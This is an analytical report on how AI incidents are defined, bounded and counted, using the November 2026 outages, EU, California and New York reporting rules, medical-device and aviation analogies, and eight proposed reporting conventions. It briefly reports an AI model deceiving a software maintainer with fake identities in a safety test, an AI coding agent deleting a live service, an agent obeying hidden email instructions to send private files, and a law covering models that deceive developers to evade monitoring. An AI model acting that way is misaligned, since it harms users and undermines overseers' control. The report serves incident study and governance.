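Several large American organisations lost important computer systems between 12 and 17 November 2026. The main question in these cases is how far back to trace the causes, because the AI in the best-known explanation is several steps away from the harm. The stated causes below come from *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) and *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026).

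| Outage | Cause given by the organisation | Link to patches for flaws that AI found |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's email service | Two bugs, one of them undetected for three months, with increased traffic and reduced server capacity | None established |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | A flood of network traffic that destabilised old equipment | None established |
| United Airlines | A technology problem | None established |
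| Apple | A technical issue | None established |
| Chase, the retail bank of JPMorgan Chase | An internal software bug | Reported |
| The classified network of the National Security Agency (NSA) | None specified | Reported |

Bank of America and Wells Fargo also had outages that week. According to the explanation that links the banks and the NSA to AI, AI models found flaws in software that the organisations use. Attackers have similar models, so staff rushed to install patches before anyone could exploit the flaws. Some patches then overwhelmed or broke the systems they were meant to protect.

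The evidence for this is second-hand. In *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, Stanciuc (2026) relays a Washington Sun story based on three people familiar with private talks where bank executives and the NSA gave members of Congress this explanation. In *'A failure of implementation'*, Forlini (2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team said botched patches were linked to both the NSA and banking outages. Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, so his staff may have been relying on the same talks, and the two reports may not be independent.

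Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, went further and attributed the week's disruptions to companies patching "on much larger scale" than before. His statement doesn't establish that patching caused any particular outage, but patching has increased. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

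People who commented on the outages stopped at different steps.

| Who | Where the explanation stops | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chase | A bug in its own software | None mentioned |
| Liz Fong-Jones, Honeycomb | One overloaded system bringing down the next | None |
| Amit Shah, InstaLILY AI | A person approving a patch without seeing which systems it affects | Finds the flaw but may not know what the fix will break |
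| David Woods, Ohio State University | Organisations cutting tests and safeguards to work faster and more cheaply | One of the technologies they rush to adopt |
| Mark Warner | People's inability to manage the consequences of AI quickly enough | The main source of pressure |
| Markwayne Mullin, Homeland Security Secretary | AI systems that write and change code | A possible direct contributor |

Mullin's suggestion differs from the others that involve AI because, if an AI system wrote a faulty change, its own output was wrong. In the reported explanation for the banks and the NSA, the AI found real flaws, and the damage came from how people responded. None of the published accounts gives evidence that AI wrote the failed patches.

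Finding the flaws could still be a but-for cause. If the models had found fewer, staff would have had fewer patches to install at once and more time to test each one. But the programmers who wrote the flawed code, perhaps many years ago, also meet the but-for test, and nobody in the table traces the failure back to them. Rasmussen's stop rules may explain why. AI is a familiar culprit in 2026. A remedy is also available, since a bill in the House of Representatives already targets the speed of AI bug hunting, while nobody can do much about a programmer's mistake from long ago.

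People who accept the patching explanation still disagree about whether anything failed. Shah calls the disruption "a failure of implementation". Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance sees it as a necessary phase, like closing a cracked bridge for repairs before it collapses. His comparison works for a patch that caused a short outage but prevented a serious attack. It doesn't justify skipping a test that would have let the patch prevent the attack without causing the outage.

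The cluster of outages may also need less explaining than it seemed to at the time. Downdetector, which collects users' complaints, received nearly 6 million US problem reports in the week to 16 November, the highest weekly total in a year. Yet it recorded only three major outages in the previous 30 days, when five would be typical. An analyst who looked only at that week would see a crisis rather than a fairly quiet month that ended badly.

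### When repeated failures count as one

Moving the boundaries in time also changes how many incidents an investigation counts. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that nobody has settled when a single incident begins and ends, whether recurrences of the same failure are one incident or many, or how to count harm that one model spreads across many people or deployments.

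Suppose three companies build medical apps on the same AI model, and the model gives 40 patients the same wrong dose. An engineer deciding what to repair can count one fault. A regulator checking whether the companies tested their apps would count three deployments, and a court awarding compensation would count 40 patients.

Each of these counts can mislead when someone uses it to answer a different question. If a database records a single incident, this model looks no worse than one that harmed a single patient. If it records 40, a popular model will look more dangerous than a rarely used one with the same fault, unless the analyst divides by how often people use each. Similarly, the 1,593 stops that Waymo's cars made during the San Francisco power cut could be counted as one incident or more than a thousand.

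Repeated failures aren't always independent. In the AI Security Institute's test, for example, some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. Similar outputs can also have different causes, especially if the developer has updated the model between them.

A merged count also hides what the developer knew. The first wrong dose may surprise everyone. If the developer learns of it and leaves the model running, the next wrong dose follows from a new decision, and the developer deserves more blame for it. An investigator can see this only if the record includes the date of each failure.

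NHTSA's handling of Cruise avoided some of these problems. Two weeks after the San Francisco crash, it opened one investigation into whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians, and identified four incidents. This let the agency look for a common fault while still counting each incident separately. Cruise had reported only two of the incidents, but the agency didn't have to rely on that count because the other two came from social media.

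### Whether the search always ends in "society"

If an investigator can always ask for an earlier cause, the search seems bound to end in commercial pressure, weak laws or human nature. Sceptics object that every report would then reach the same conclusion, which nobody could act on. The November outages partly support this objection. Every large bank was under pressure to patch quickly, but they didn't all lose service that week, so the pressure can't explain why one bank's systems failed on a particular Monday. To explain that, an investigator needs to know which patch the staff installed and what they hadn't tested.

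Earlier causes can still be specific. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, traces several disasters to human failures "committed long before an emergency state could be recognized". Each failure was necessary for the disaster but not enough to produce it. Rasmussen, in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, divides the system that manages risk into levels, from legislators through managers and work planners to operators. "Society" in this scheme includes people who can make particular decisions. Uber's removal of the second operator from its test cars was a remote cause of the Tempe crash, but it was also a specific decision that the company later reversed.

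The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) has written guidance on when to stop investigating. Under this guidance, investigators should continue, budget permitting, while they are still finding significant safety issues that somebody could practicably address, and stop when they reach factors that no organisation could reasonably be expected to deal with. They judge what is practicable by considering the level of risk, what people know about the problem, whether a suitable remedy exists and what it would cost.

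The ATSB still lets investigators report an issue that is impracticable to fix if the risk is intolerable or if another organisation could remove the obstacle to fixing it. Explaining the background to the last issue on the list can also be useful. For example, an industry-wide shortage of training pilots may help explain one airline's poor training, and mentioning it may discourage the media from blaming that airline alone. The ATSB would not make the shortage a formal finding unless some organisation or group could do something about it.

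This rule answers the objection for investigations that aim to prevent accidents, but it also formalises the habit Lundberg warned about. A remedy that is too expensive after one accident might be worthwhile after ten with the same cause. If all ten reports leave out the cause because fixing it was impractical, nobody will notice that it has recurred. Recording the background helps, as long as later investigators can search for it.

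Inquiries with other purposes need different stop rules. An engineer repairing Cruise's software could stop at the collision detector and the map. The DMV also had to know whether it could trust the company's account of a crash, so it had to investigate the meetings on 3 October. A legislator considering limits on AI bug hunting has to go back at least as far as the pressure to patch, and should compare the outages with the attacks that patching may have prevented.

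The ATSB describes individuals' actions as indicators of the real problems, not as the problems themselves. That makes sense for an agency that wants to change procedures and organisations. A court trying the Nissan driver would have to treat the driver's decisions, including the decision to flee, as the real problem.

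## What existing reporting rules count as an AI incident

Most investigations begin with a reported event, so a reporting rule sets a boundary before any investigator does. In the rules that now cover AI, much depends on the words that connect the AI system to the harm. A rule that covers systems "implicated" in harm can include one that worked perfectly, which a rule limited to "malfunction" would exclude. These words matter more because, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, the AI laws of the European Union, California and New York don't define the general term "incident".

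### "Implicated" and "leads to"

The AI Incident Database collects any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system "is implicated". The system only has to be involved, so the editors can include an event without proof of harm or a finding on what caused it. The Cost Explorer outage could therefore enter the database along with Amazon's denial that AI was the cause.

The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of at least one AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" a listed harm. The list covers injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Because "use" is listed separately from "malfunction", a system that works as designed can still be part of an incident. The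 paper's notes extend "use" to misuse and to purposes the developer never intended. They also include incidents that arise from the interaction of several AI systems, so an interaction failure counts even if nobody can say which system failed.

This is also an involvement test, but "leads to" requires a causal link. If a surgeon's hand slips and injures the patient while an AI system transcribes the operation, the system was in use, but its use didn't lead to the injury.

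The OECD puts near misses in a separate class, "AI hazards", which also includes risks that haven't yet produced any event. STPA uses "hazard" differently, to mean a state of the system.

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists the possible links between an AI system and an incident. Someone filing a report can select several.

| Link | Type | Example given |
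|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | Direct | A self-driving car misreads road signals and crashes |
| Contributing factor | Direct | Traffic software adds to congestion during an emergency |
| Failure to act | Direct | A fraud detector misses suspicious transactions |
| Overreliance or intentional misuse | Indirect | A physician accepts a wrong treatment that an AI tool suggested |
| Human error by a developer, operator or user | Indirect | An operator misinterprets the system's recommendations |
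| Failure to comply with the law | Indirect | A system violates data protection rules |

Operator error in this scheme includes "incorrect system configuration". Amazon attributed the December outage to misconfigured access controls. That explanation would fit one of the options on the form, so it would not be a reason to leave the outage unreported.

The line between direct and indirect links is less satisfactory. The self-driving car and the medical tool both produce a wrong output, but the medical tool's link is indirect because a physician accepted the suggestion. Counting only direct links would exclude many cases in which a person was supposed to catch the machine's mistake. The scheme also puts a doctor who overtrusts a tool in the same category as someone who uses facial recognition to spy on people.

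Unusually, a third catalogue, the AIAAIC Repository, counts an event as an incident only if it "becomes public", according to the definition that Sidhu and colleagues quote. An accident that a hospital keeps confidential therefore doesn't count.

### The EU's serious incident

Under the EU AI Act, a *serious incident* is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

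The Act's definition is probably an involvement test with a causal link, like the OECD's. It includes "incident" as well as "malfunctioning", which suggests that a system can qualify without malfunctioning. With "malfunctioning" alone, it would be a fault test. The word "indirectly" also allows for a person's decision between the output and the harm. But the Act doesn't mention "use", so a provider can more easily argue that an accident was not an incident "of" its system.

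Near misses don't count. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered events that "might have led" to such harm, but the final Act omits those words.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report serious incidents to the national authority where the incident happened. The provider must report immediately once it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must do so no later than two days after it, or in some cases the deployer, learns of an incident involving critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for most other cases. The company that sells the system therefore makes the first judgement about causation, but it can't wait for proof because a reasonable likelihood is enough to require a report.

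### When the EU duties apply

In July 2026 a European Union regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act, postponing the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set most of their requirements. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

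The omnibus did not postpone Article 73, which is in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* concludes that the reporting duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to high-risk systems in one part of Annex I. The original Act had set the date for those systems a year later, in August 2027.

This reading has two difficulties. First, the duty applies to high-risk systems, but the article that says which systems are high-risk doesn't apply yet. Second, under the omnibus, the Act applies to systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Taken literally, this exempts a system sold today from Article 73 unless someone redesigns it after 2028. The duty may therefore be in force but bind hardly anyone, and a provider that wants to be safe should probably report anyway.

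Under the EU AI Act, a deployer such as a hospital must tell the provider about a serious incident, but that duty has been postponed. Until it applies, the Act does not require anyone at the hospital to pass on what the provider would need to know.

The Commission's guidance hasn't resolved these questions. The European Commission opened a consultation on its draft on 26 September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, comments were due by 7 November and the Commission expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. As the omnibus took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported that the final guidance had still not appeared.

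Under the omnibus, who receives a report also depends on who built the model. The report goes to the Commission's AI Office if the same company or group developed both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system based on it, and normally to a national authority if the system uses another company's model. Some reports go to national authorities even when the same company or group developed both, including those about products covered by Annex I.

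Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission published a reporting template in November 2025. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

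### California and New York

California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) summarises, applies to companies that train the largest AI models. They must report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
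2. Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Evaluations designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

The law's test combines involvement and fault. A theft of weights can be reportable even if the model was not at fault, while the fourth kind of incident concerns the model's own conduct. Only the fourth kind is reportable without harm, so the law covers one type of near miss and no others.

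The law's list is narrow enough to exclude the AI Security Institute's test. Mythos 5 used fake identities to deceive the maintainer of a software project, but the law covers only deceiving the developer. The other three kinds of incident don't apply either, because no harm resulted. The AI Incident Database could list the events as a near harm.

SB 53 also addresses system boundaries in its definition of *catastrophic risk*, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model does one of a few specified things, such as evading control. The definition excludes harm from a model "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute, so a developer can blame the surrounding software only if its model's part was minor.

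New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version relied on thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, New York will give large developers 72 hours to report an incident, whereas California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

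### Aircraft and medical devices

Aviation has used an involvement test for decades. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the treaty that established the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), defines an accident as an occurrence "associated with the operation of an aircraft" that has results such as death, serious injury, major structural damage or a missing aircraft. The classification is the same whether the cause was a pilot's mistake, a cracked wing or a badly written procedure.

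The definition covers the period from when anyone boards intending to fly until everyone has left the aircraft, so its length varies with the flight, unlike the fixed 30 seconds in the American rule for automated cars. It excludes injuries from natural causes and those that people inflict on themselves or each other. Damage confined to a single engine isn't enough to make an accident.

Annex 13 classifies near misses separately from accidents. An *incident* is any occurrence other than an accident that affects or could affect safe operation, and a *serious incident* is one with a high probability of an accident. Annex 13 also states that the sole objective of an investigation is prevention, not to apportion blame or liability. This makes a broad test easier to accept, because filing a report does not mean accusing anyone.

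The US rule for medical devices is closer to an AI vendor's situation. Manufacturers must report when information reasonably suggests that a device "may have caused or contributed to" a death or serious injury. The device need only have been a possible factor, and the regulation lists failure, malfunction, user error, and poor design, manufacture or labelling as ways it could have been one. User error is therefore a reason to report under this rule, whereas Amazon used the phrase to settle the question of blame. A report isn't necessarily an admission that the device was to blame.

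Manufacturers must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to death or serious injury. This covers many near misses, but not every malfunction.

| Rule | Type of test | Near misses | Who reports, and by when |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Involvement | Included | Anyone may; no deadline |
| OECD definition | Involvement with a causal link | Separate class | No duty; no deadline |
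| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Probably involvement with a causal link | Excluded | Provider; 2, 10 or 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | A list of specified events | One kind only | Developer of the largest models; 15 days or 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same list | One kind only | Large developer; 72 hours |
| ICAO Annex 13 | Involvement | Separate classes | The state where it happened notifies the other states concerned, with minimum delay |
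| US medical-device rule | Involvement with a possible causal link | Malfunctions likely to do serious harm if repeated | Manufacturer, 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent; hospital, 10 working days |

### A dose that lost its unit

Suppose a hospital buys an AI assistant that recommends drug doses. The vendor rents the model from a large AI developer. It sells the assistant as a medical device, which includes the integration software that connects the model to the hospital's ordering screen. For one patient, the model correctly recommends 5 mg of liquid morphine. The integration software passes on the number without the unit, and the screen fills in its default, millilitres. The hospital stocks a concentrate of 20 mg per millilitre, so the order is for 100 mg, 20 times the right dose. A busy nurse approves it, and the patient stops breathing and suffers permanent brain damage.

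The table shows the EU duties as if they already applied in full. It uses the aviation definition by analogy, with the assistant in place of the aircraft.

| Rule | Report required? | From whom | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | No, but the event qualifies | Anyone who chooses to | "Implicated" |
| OECD definition | No, but the event qualifies | Anyone who chooses to | "Use" and "indirectly" |
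| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No | | An exception for medical devices |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Yes | The vendor, within 10 days | "Malfunction" |
| California and New York | No | | "Catastrophic risk" |
| Aviation definition, by analogy | Yes | The hospital, as operator | "Operation" |
| US medical-device rule | Yes | The hospital to the vendor, then the vendor to the regulator | "Contributed" |

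The patient's injury is serious harm to health, but the EU AI Act would not require a report of it. Article 73 limits reports about medical devices to infringements of fundamental rights, because device law already requires reports of injuries. The authorities would learn of the case, though it might never appear in statistics on AI incidents.

In California and New York, the event would probably not be reportable even if it injured 60 patients, because the model's output was correct and the model didn't escape control or do anything else on the list.

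The model's correct answer doesn't exempt the vendor from reporting under either set of device rules, because the vendor's product includes the integration software. If the hospital's own technicians had written that software, the patient's injury would be the same. But the vendor's device would have worked, and it would be doubtful whether the European rules required a report. The European definition also covers inadequate instructions and use errors "due to ergonomic features", but the screen with the misleading default would belong to the hospital. The American rule would probably still require a report, since the assistant may have been a factor in the injury.

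None of the rules that cover the event would exclude it because the nurse approved the order, though the approval may affect what the hospital does about the nurse.

If the nurse had noticed and corrected the error, the database could list the event as a near harm and the OECD would class it as a hazard. The vendor would still have to report it under both sets of device rules. The European rules cover malfunctions that might have led to serious harm, and the other set applies because the same malfunction could easily cause an overdose next time. The EU AI Act, California and New York would not require a report.

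In the United States, the first boundary is the legal definition of a medical device. It excludes some software that supports a professional's decisions, provided that the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. If the assistant met that condition, the hospital and the vendor would have no duty to report it under the device rule. The exemption is based on the assumption that the professional will check the recommendations, but this nurse did not.

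### How editors handle unclear cases

People who run incident databases know that their definitions don't settle every case. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth et al., 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents and two taxonomies applied to them. It finds that some patterns of incident are inherently ambiguous, and that uncertainty about the cause, the extent and severity of the harm, and the technical details is unavoidable. It recommends processes that tolerate this uncertainty.

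That advice suits a public database, whose editors work largely from news reports and can't inspect a company's logs. Sidhu and colleagues, citing Paeth and colleagues, say that even deployers may be unable to monitor everything relevant, including the context that users supplied.

*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed that the AI Incident Database add "issues", a second class for submissions that show a risk of harm without a harmful event, and "variants", for systems that produce many similar incidents. The database hosts several taxonomies on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. One of them lets coders mark a technical cause as "known" or only "potential". None of the taxonomies yet covers the whole database.

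There seems to be no published measure of how often people agree on whether an event is an AI incident. The nearest measurements concern failures inside multi-agent systems, where annotators agreed with each other fairly well when they had a fixed taxonomy or a strict rule, but poorly when they had neither. Those annotators also had logs to read, whereas incident coders usually have a few newspaper articles.

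The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that, since November 2024, two OpenAI models have sorted clusters of news articles into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the monitor gives the event the most common label. If the models label two of three articles about an incident as hazard reports, the monitor records a hazard. Whether an event counts as harm or a near miss can therefore depend on how many articles described the harm clearly. The methodology does not report how often the models agree with human coders.

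When an event first enters the monitor, another model uses the top three articles to write the summary and assign details such as severity. The entry may therefore preserve an early account of who was to blame, and possibly an error such as the "unauthorized changes" in the monitor's entry on the Cost Explorer outage.

### What different boundaries do to the numbers

Suppose 100 harmful medication errors occur in a year while the hospital's assistant is in use. The model gives a wrong dose in 20 of them, the integration software garbles a correct dose in 30, and a nurse misreads a correct display in 50. The next year the vendor replaces the integration software, which removes those 30 errors, and nothing else changes.

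| What the hospital counts | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults in the model | 20 | 20 | None |
| Faults in the model or the integration software | 50 | 20 | Down 60% |
| Every harmful error while the assistant was in use | 100 | 70 | Down 30% |

A buyer comparing two hospitals that used different rows could easily choose the worse product. The last row is the safest basis for comparison because staff can fill it in without deciding who was at fault. But it needs a denominator, such as the number of orders handled, because an assistant that handles a million orders will be present at more errors than one that handles a thousand.

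The last row also can't show that the assistant caused 70 errors, since nurses misread displays before AI existed. An engineer choosing what to repair needs the other two rows. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents by their effects and lists several purposes for the data, including preventing repeats and estimating risks for insurance. A record of both the AI's involvement and the suspected faults could serve all of these purposes.

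Incident totals also depend on whether they include near misses. Sidhu and colleagues note that Dixon and Frase (2025) build on the OECD's definition but use "AI incident" for near misses too, so two databases can cite the same source and count different events. A count that includes near misses rises when staff become more willing to report them, and that willingness is usually a sign of better safety.

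The public databases differ greatly in size. The AI Incident Database had reached incident number 1442 by April 2026, more than five years after its launch. The OECD gives two figures for its monitor on the same page, about 10 incidents and hazards a day and an average of 30. The monitor would add 1,442 entries in under five months at the lower rate and in about seven weeks at the higher one. It grows faster because the OECD includes hazards and searches the world's news automatically, while people review each submission to the AI Incident Database.

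The two also split events differently. The OECD adds articles to an event for four days and warns that later ones are likely to become separate events. California suspended Cruise's permit 22 days after the San Francisco crash, so the OECD's method would probably have recorded the suspension as a second event. A database that stores repeats as variants tends instead to combine events, so one entry can represent many injured people.

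Blame can affect which incidents are counted before anyone applies a definition. The OECD's search retrieves only news events tagged with AI-related concepts. If a company attributes an outage to a configuration error and reporters repeat this without mentioning AI, the search may miss the event. Companies' own systems miss events too. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. A rule that relies only on what providers detect would leave out harm that only a nurse or a patient can see.

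## Proposed boundary conventions for AI incident reports

The fields on an incident report form can set the system boundary without anyone noticing. The eight conventions proposed below would make the person filing the report draw that boundary openly. They are based on the cases and methods described so far, and much of their content comes from existing designs. No regulator or database has adopted them, and nobody has tested them.

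### What existing designs record

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of an agent's incidents into three groups. *System factors*, such as the agent's training, standing instructions and harness, stay the same from one use to the next. *Contextual factors* are the task, tools and information the agent had in a particular use. *Cognitive errors* are visible flaws in how the agent took in information, interpreted it, chose an action or carried it out. (The term doesn't imply that an agent thinks as a person does.) Suppose an agent follows instructions hidden in an email and sends private files to a stranger. The lack of a filter for such instructions is a system factor, the email is a contextual factor, and treating the hidden text as the user's request is a cognitive error.

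Investigators need evidence to tell which factors applied. Ezell and colleagues separate what a report should contain from what companies should keep in case an investigator asks for it.

| Evidence | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted extracts | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times |
| The AI system | Exact versions, links to public documentation | Change logs, training details, test results |
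| Tools | Each tool's name, version and possible actions | What the agent did with the tool, any errors, and how the agent got access |

Separate logs for each component help most in drawing boundaries, because they show where a correct output turned into a wrong one. The three groups help less, because excessive permissions count as a contextual factor and no group has an obvious place for a supervisor who approved a bad command. Ezell and colleagues accept that system and context can overlap, and advise analysts to choose the category that best helps them find a repair. Two analysts who follow this advice may sort the same incident differently, which doesn't harm the repair but makes incident statistics less reliable.

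Sidhu and colleagues propose a template for initial, follow-up and final reports, linked by a shared number. Reporters mark dates and quantities as known, estimated or unknown. They first describe what the system visibly did, without explaining it, and then list suspected factors in a separate field. This improves on the European Commission's template, which includes the question "What went wrong with the system?" A company that reasoned as Amazon did about Kiro could truthfully answer "nothing". But Sidhu and colleagues' template has no field for who approved the harmful action or who could have stopped it. Reporters also tick boxes such as "system issue" or "user behaviour", and two reporters may mean different things by the same box.

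Other researchers come closer to a list of components. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) suggests that people coding incidents for insurance research record the layers involved, from the prompt and the model to identity, workflow and governance, and note which evidence is available and which is missing. *FLARE-AI* (2026) compares existing report forms and checks whether they have a field for other components that the problem affected. Such a field is useful, but affected components and contributing components need separate lists. The AI Incident Database mixed them up when it named Cost Explorer as an implicated AI system.

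Wei and Heim drew lessons for AI from nine American industries, including aviation, rail and nuclear power, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They found that a reporting system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because people who expect a fine don't volunteer information. The US aviation regulator handed its voluntary reporting system to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, and the system has collected more than two million reports since 1975. NASA also runs a similar system for the railways, but only 23 of 800 companies joined, so having a neutral recipient is not enough. Wei and Heim think AI developers may also be reluctant to take part, since they compete hard and have been slow to share technical details.

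### The eight conventions

The *harmful action* is the command, movement or decision that led directly to the harm. It can also be a failure to act, as when Uber's car didn't brake.

1. Report an event if an AI system took part and the harm is of a kind the rule covers, whoever was at fault. An AI system took part if it issued, passed on, approved or advised the harmful action, or had the job of blocking it.
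2. List every component, person and organisation that issued, passed on or approved the harmful action, or could have blocked it. Explain any omissions.
3. Put supervisors and approvers inside the boundary, and record the time, information and authority each of them had.
4. Give separate findings for the model, the system, the product and the deployment.
5. State when the incident began and ended, and why the investigation went no further back.
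6. Name the parts that failed to fit together. Call this an interaction failure if every listed part met its specification.
7. Give no percentage of blame without the component list, the method and the range that other groupings produce.
8. Let other parties file a report with a different boundary, and keep all the reports out of liability proceedings.

A trigger based on involvement stops a company from deciding the question of fault by not filing a report. It also produces the records needed to compare errors made with and without AI tools. The word "advised" covers the Amazon engineer who followed an AI tool's wrong advice. The trigger doesn't cover cases where an AI system found a software flaw and people then wrote and installed a faulty patch. This exclusion is debatable, because the patch might not have existed without the AI. But including such cases would make a vast number of ordinary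 software failures reportable, so a voluntary box on ordinary outage reports is a better place to count them.

In the component list, "could have blocked" covers whatever a party had the means to do, whether or not the party did it. A company that could have bought a backup, for example, must list the missing backup. To limit splitting and merging, the filer makes one entry for each job that each party did. A vendor with two filters for blocking dangerous output lists them as one entry, and the customer's approval step gets a separate entry.

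Approvers belong inside the boundary because a company can otherwise leave out what they saw, which is the missing fact in the Kiro outage. An STPA analyst can leave the operator outside and assume the worst about her, but a company reporting on its own product has little reason to do so. Listing a person inside the boundary only requires the report to describe what that person could have known and done, and is not a finding of blame.

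Each report gives four findings, one each for the model, the system, the product and the deployment. *Model* and *system* have the meanings used so far. The *product* is everything the vendor supplies under one name, including ordinary software, default settings and instructions. The *deployment* is the product as one organisation ran it, with its permissions, staff and procedures. For each level, the filer chooses "malfunctioned", "worked as specified but unsafely", "no problem found" or "not known". The filer records a problem at the smallest level that contains it, so a missing filter is a finding about the system, not the model. The same record can then include both "user error" and "AI failure" without contradiction.

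A report needs to state when the incident started and ended, because people can disagree about this, as Cruise staff did over whether the crash included what the car did afterwards. The template by Sidhu and colleagues ends an incident when the system returns to normal functioning, but an injured patient may still be in hospital then. A report can therefore give one end date for the system and another for the harm. The reason investigators stopped looking for earlier causes also matters, because readers can use it to judge how much to trust the earliest cause listed. If the evidence ran out, further work may be worthwhile, but if investigators stopped at something they could fix, it may be that nobody looked further.

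If a report on an interaction failure names the parts involved, a later investigator can check whether adding another part to the list would change the finding to a fault in a single part. Adding Waymo's confirmation rule changes the finding in this way for the San Francisco power cut.

Under the seventh convention, the entry for the AI model's share in the deleted database case would be "25% to 50%, Shapley value, three groupings". The convention uses a range partly because few people would quote one that wide in a headline. A jury can still set percentages, because it is deciding who pays.

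Other parties often know things the filer doesn't. In one study that Wei and Heim cite, reports from air traffic staff made up 7% of the US records of aircraft hitting wildlife, and added details to another 7%. Legal protection should make people more willing to report. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians were more likely to file reports if courts couldn't obtain them. The Commission's step for general-purpose models is smaller. It makes clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The protection proposed here would cover the report but not the logs and messages behind it. Wei and Heim describe manufacturers using confidential settlements and protective orders to hide product defects, and protecting the underlying evidence would give companies another way to do so.

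### Four incidents under the conventions

The table shows what each record could include based on public information. The Cruise column covers only the dragging, which needs findings separate from those on the taxi's first impact.

| Entry | Kiro outage | Uber death | Cruise dragging | November 2026 outages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did AI take part? | Yes, Kiro issued the deletion | Yes, software was driving | Yes, software was driving | Not on the published evidence |
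| Listed | Model, harness, role, engineer, whoever set up the role, approval rule | Driving software, Volvo's braking, operator, her supervisors | Collision detector, map, rule for pulling over, Cruise | For each outage, the change, its author, its approver and the system that broke |
| Left out, and why | Target for AI use: no evidence that it affected this repair | Arizona's regulators: background, with no part in the trip | Nissan's driver: no control over the dragging | Authors of the old flaws: not identified |
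| Model | Not known | Kept changing its label for Herzberg, if a trained model chose the labels | Not known | None identified |
| System | Deleted a live service | Discarded her earlier positions and held back braking | Wrongly registered a side collision, then pulled over | None identified |
| Product | Not known, since Kiro's request for approval isn't public | Volvo's own braking was off | Map hid that the taxi was already in the outermost lane | Bugs at Microsoft and Chase |
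| Deployment | Role too broad, no second approval | One operator, watching a show, with few checks on her | Not known | Rushed patching, reported for Chase and the NSA |
| Parts that didn't fit | The engineer's belief and the role's real permissions | The braking pause and an operator who got no alert | The collision detector and the map | Patches and the systems they protect, if the reports are right |
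| Start and end | From the role's setup to the restored service | From the removal of the second operator to the impact | From the map error to the final stop | From each change to recovery |
| Why it stops there | Earliest step Amazon has since changed | Earliest step Uber later reversed | Earliest faults Cruise could repair | Earliest step the organisation has confirmed |

The Kiro record would contain Amazon's verdict under "deployment" and the database's verdict under "system". It would also show two gaps that only Amazon can fill. None of the first three incidents is an interaction failure, because each involved a faulty part or a person who broke the rules.

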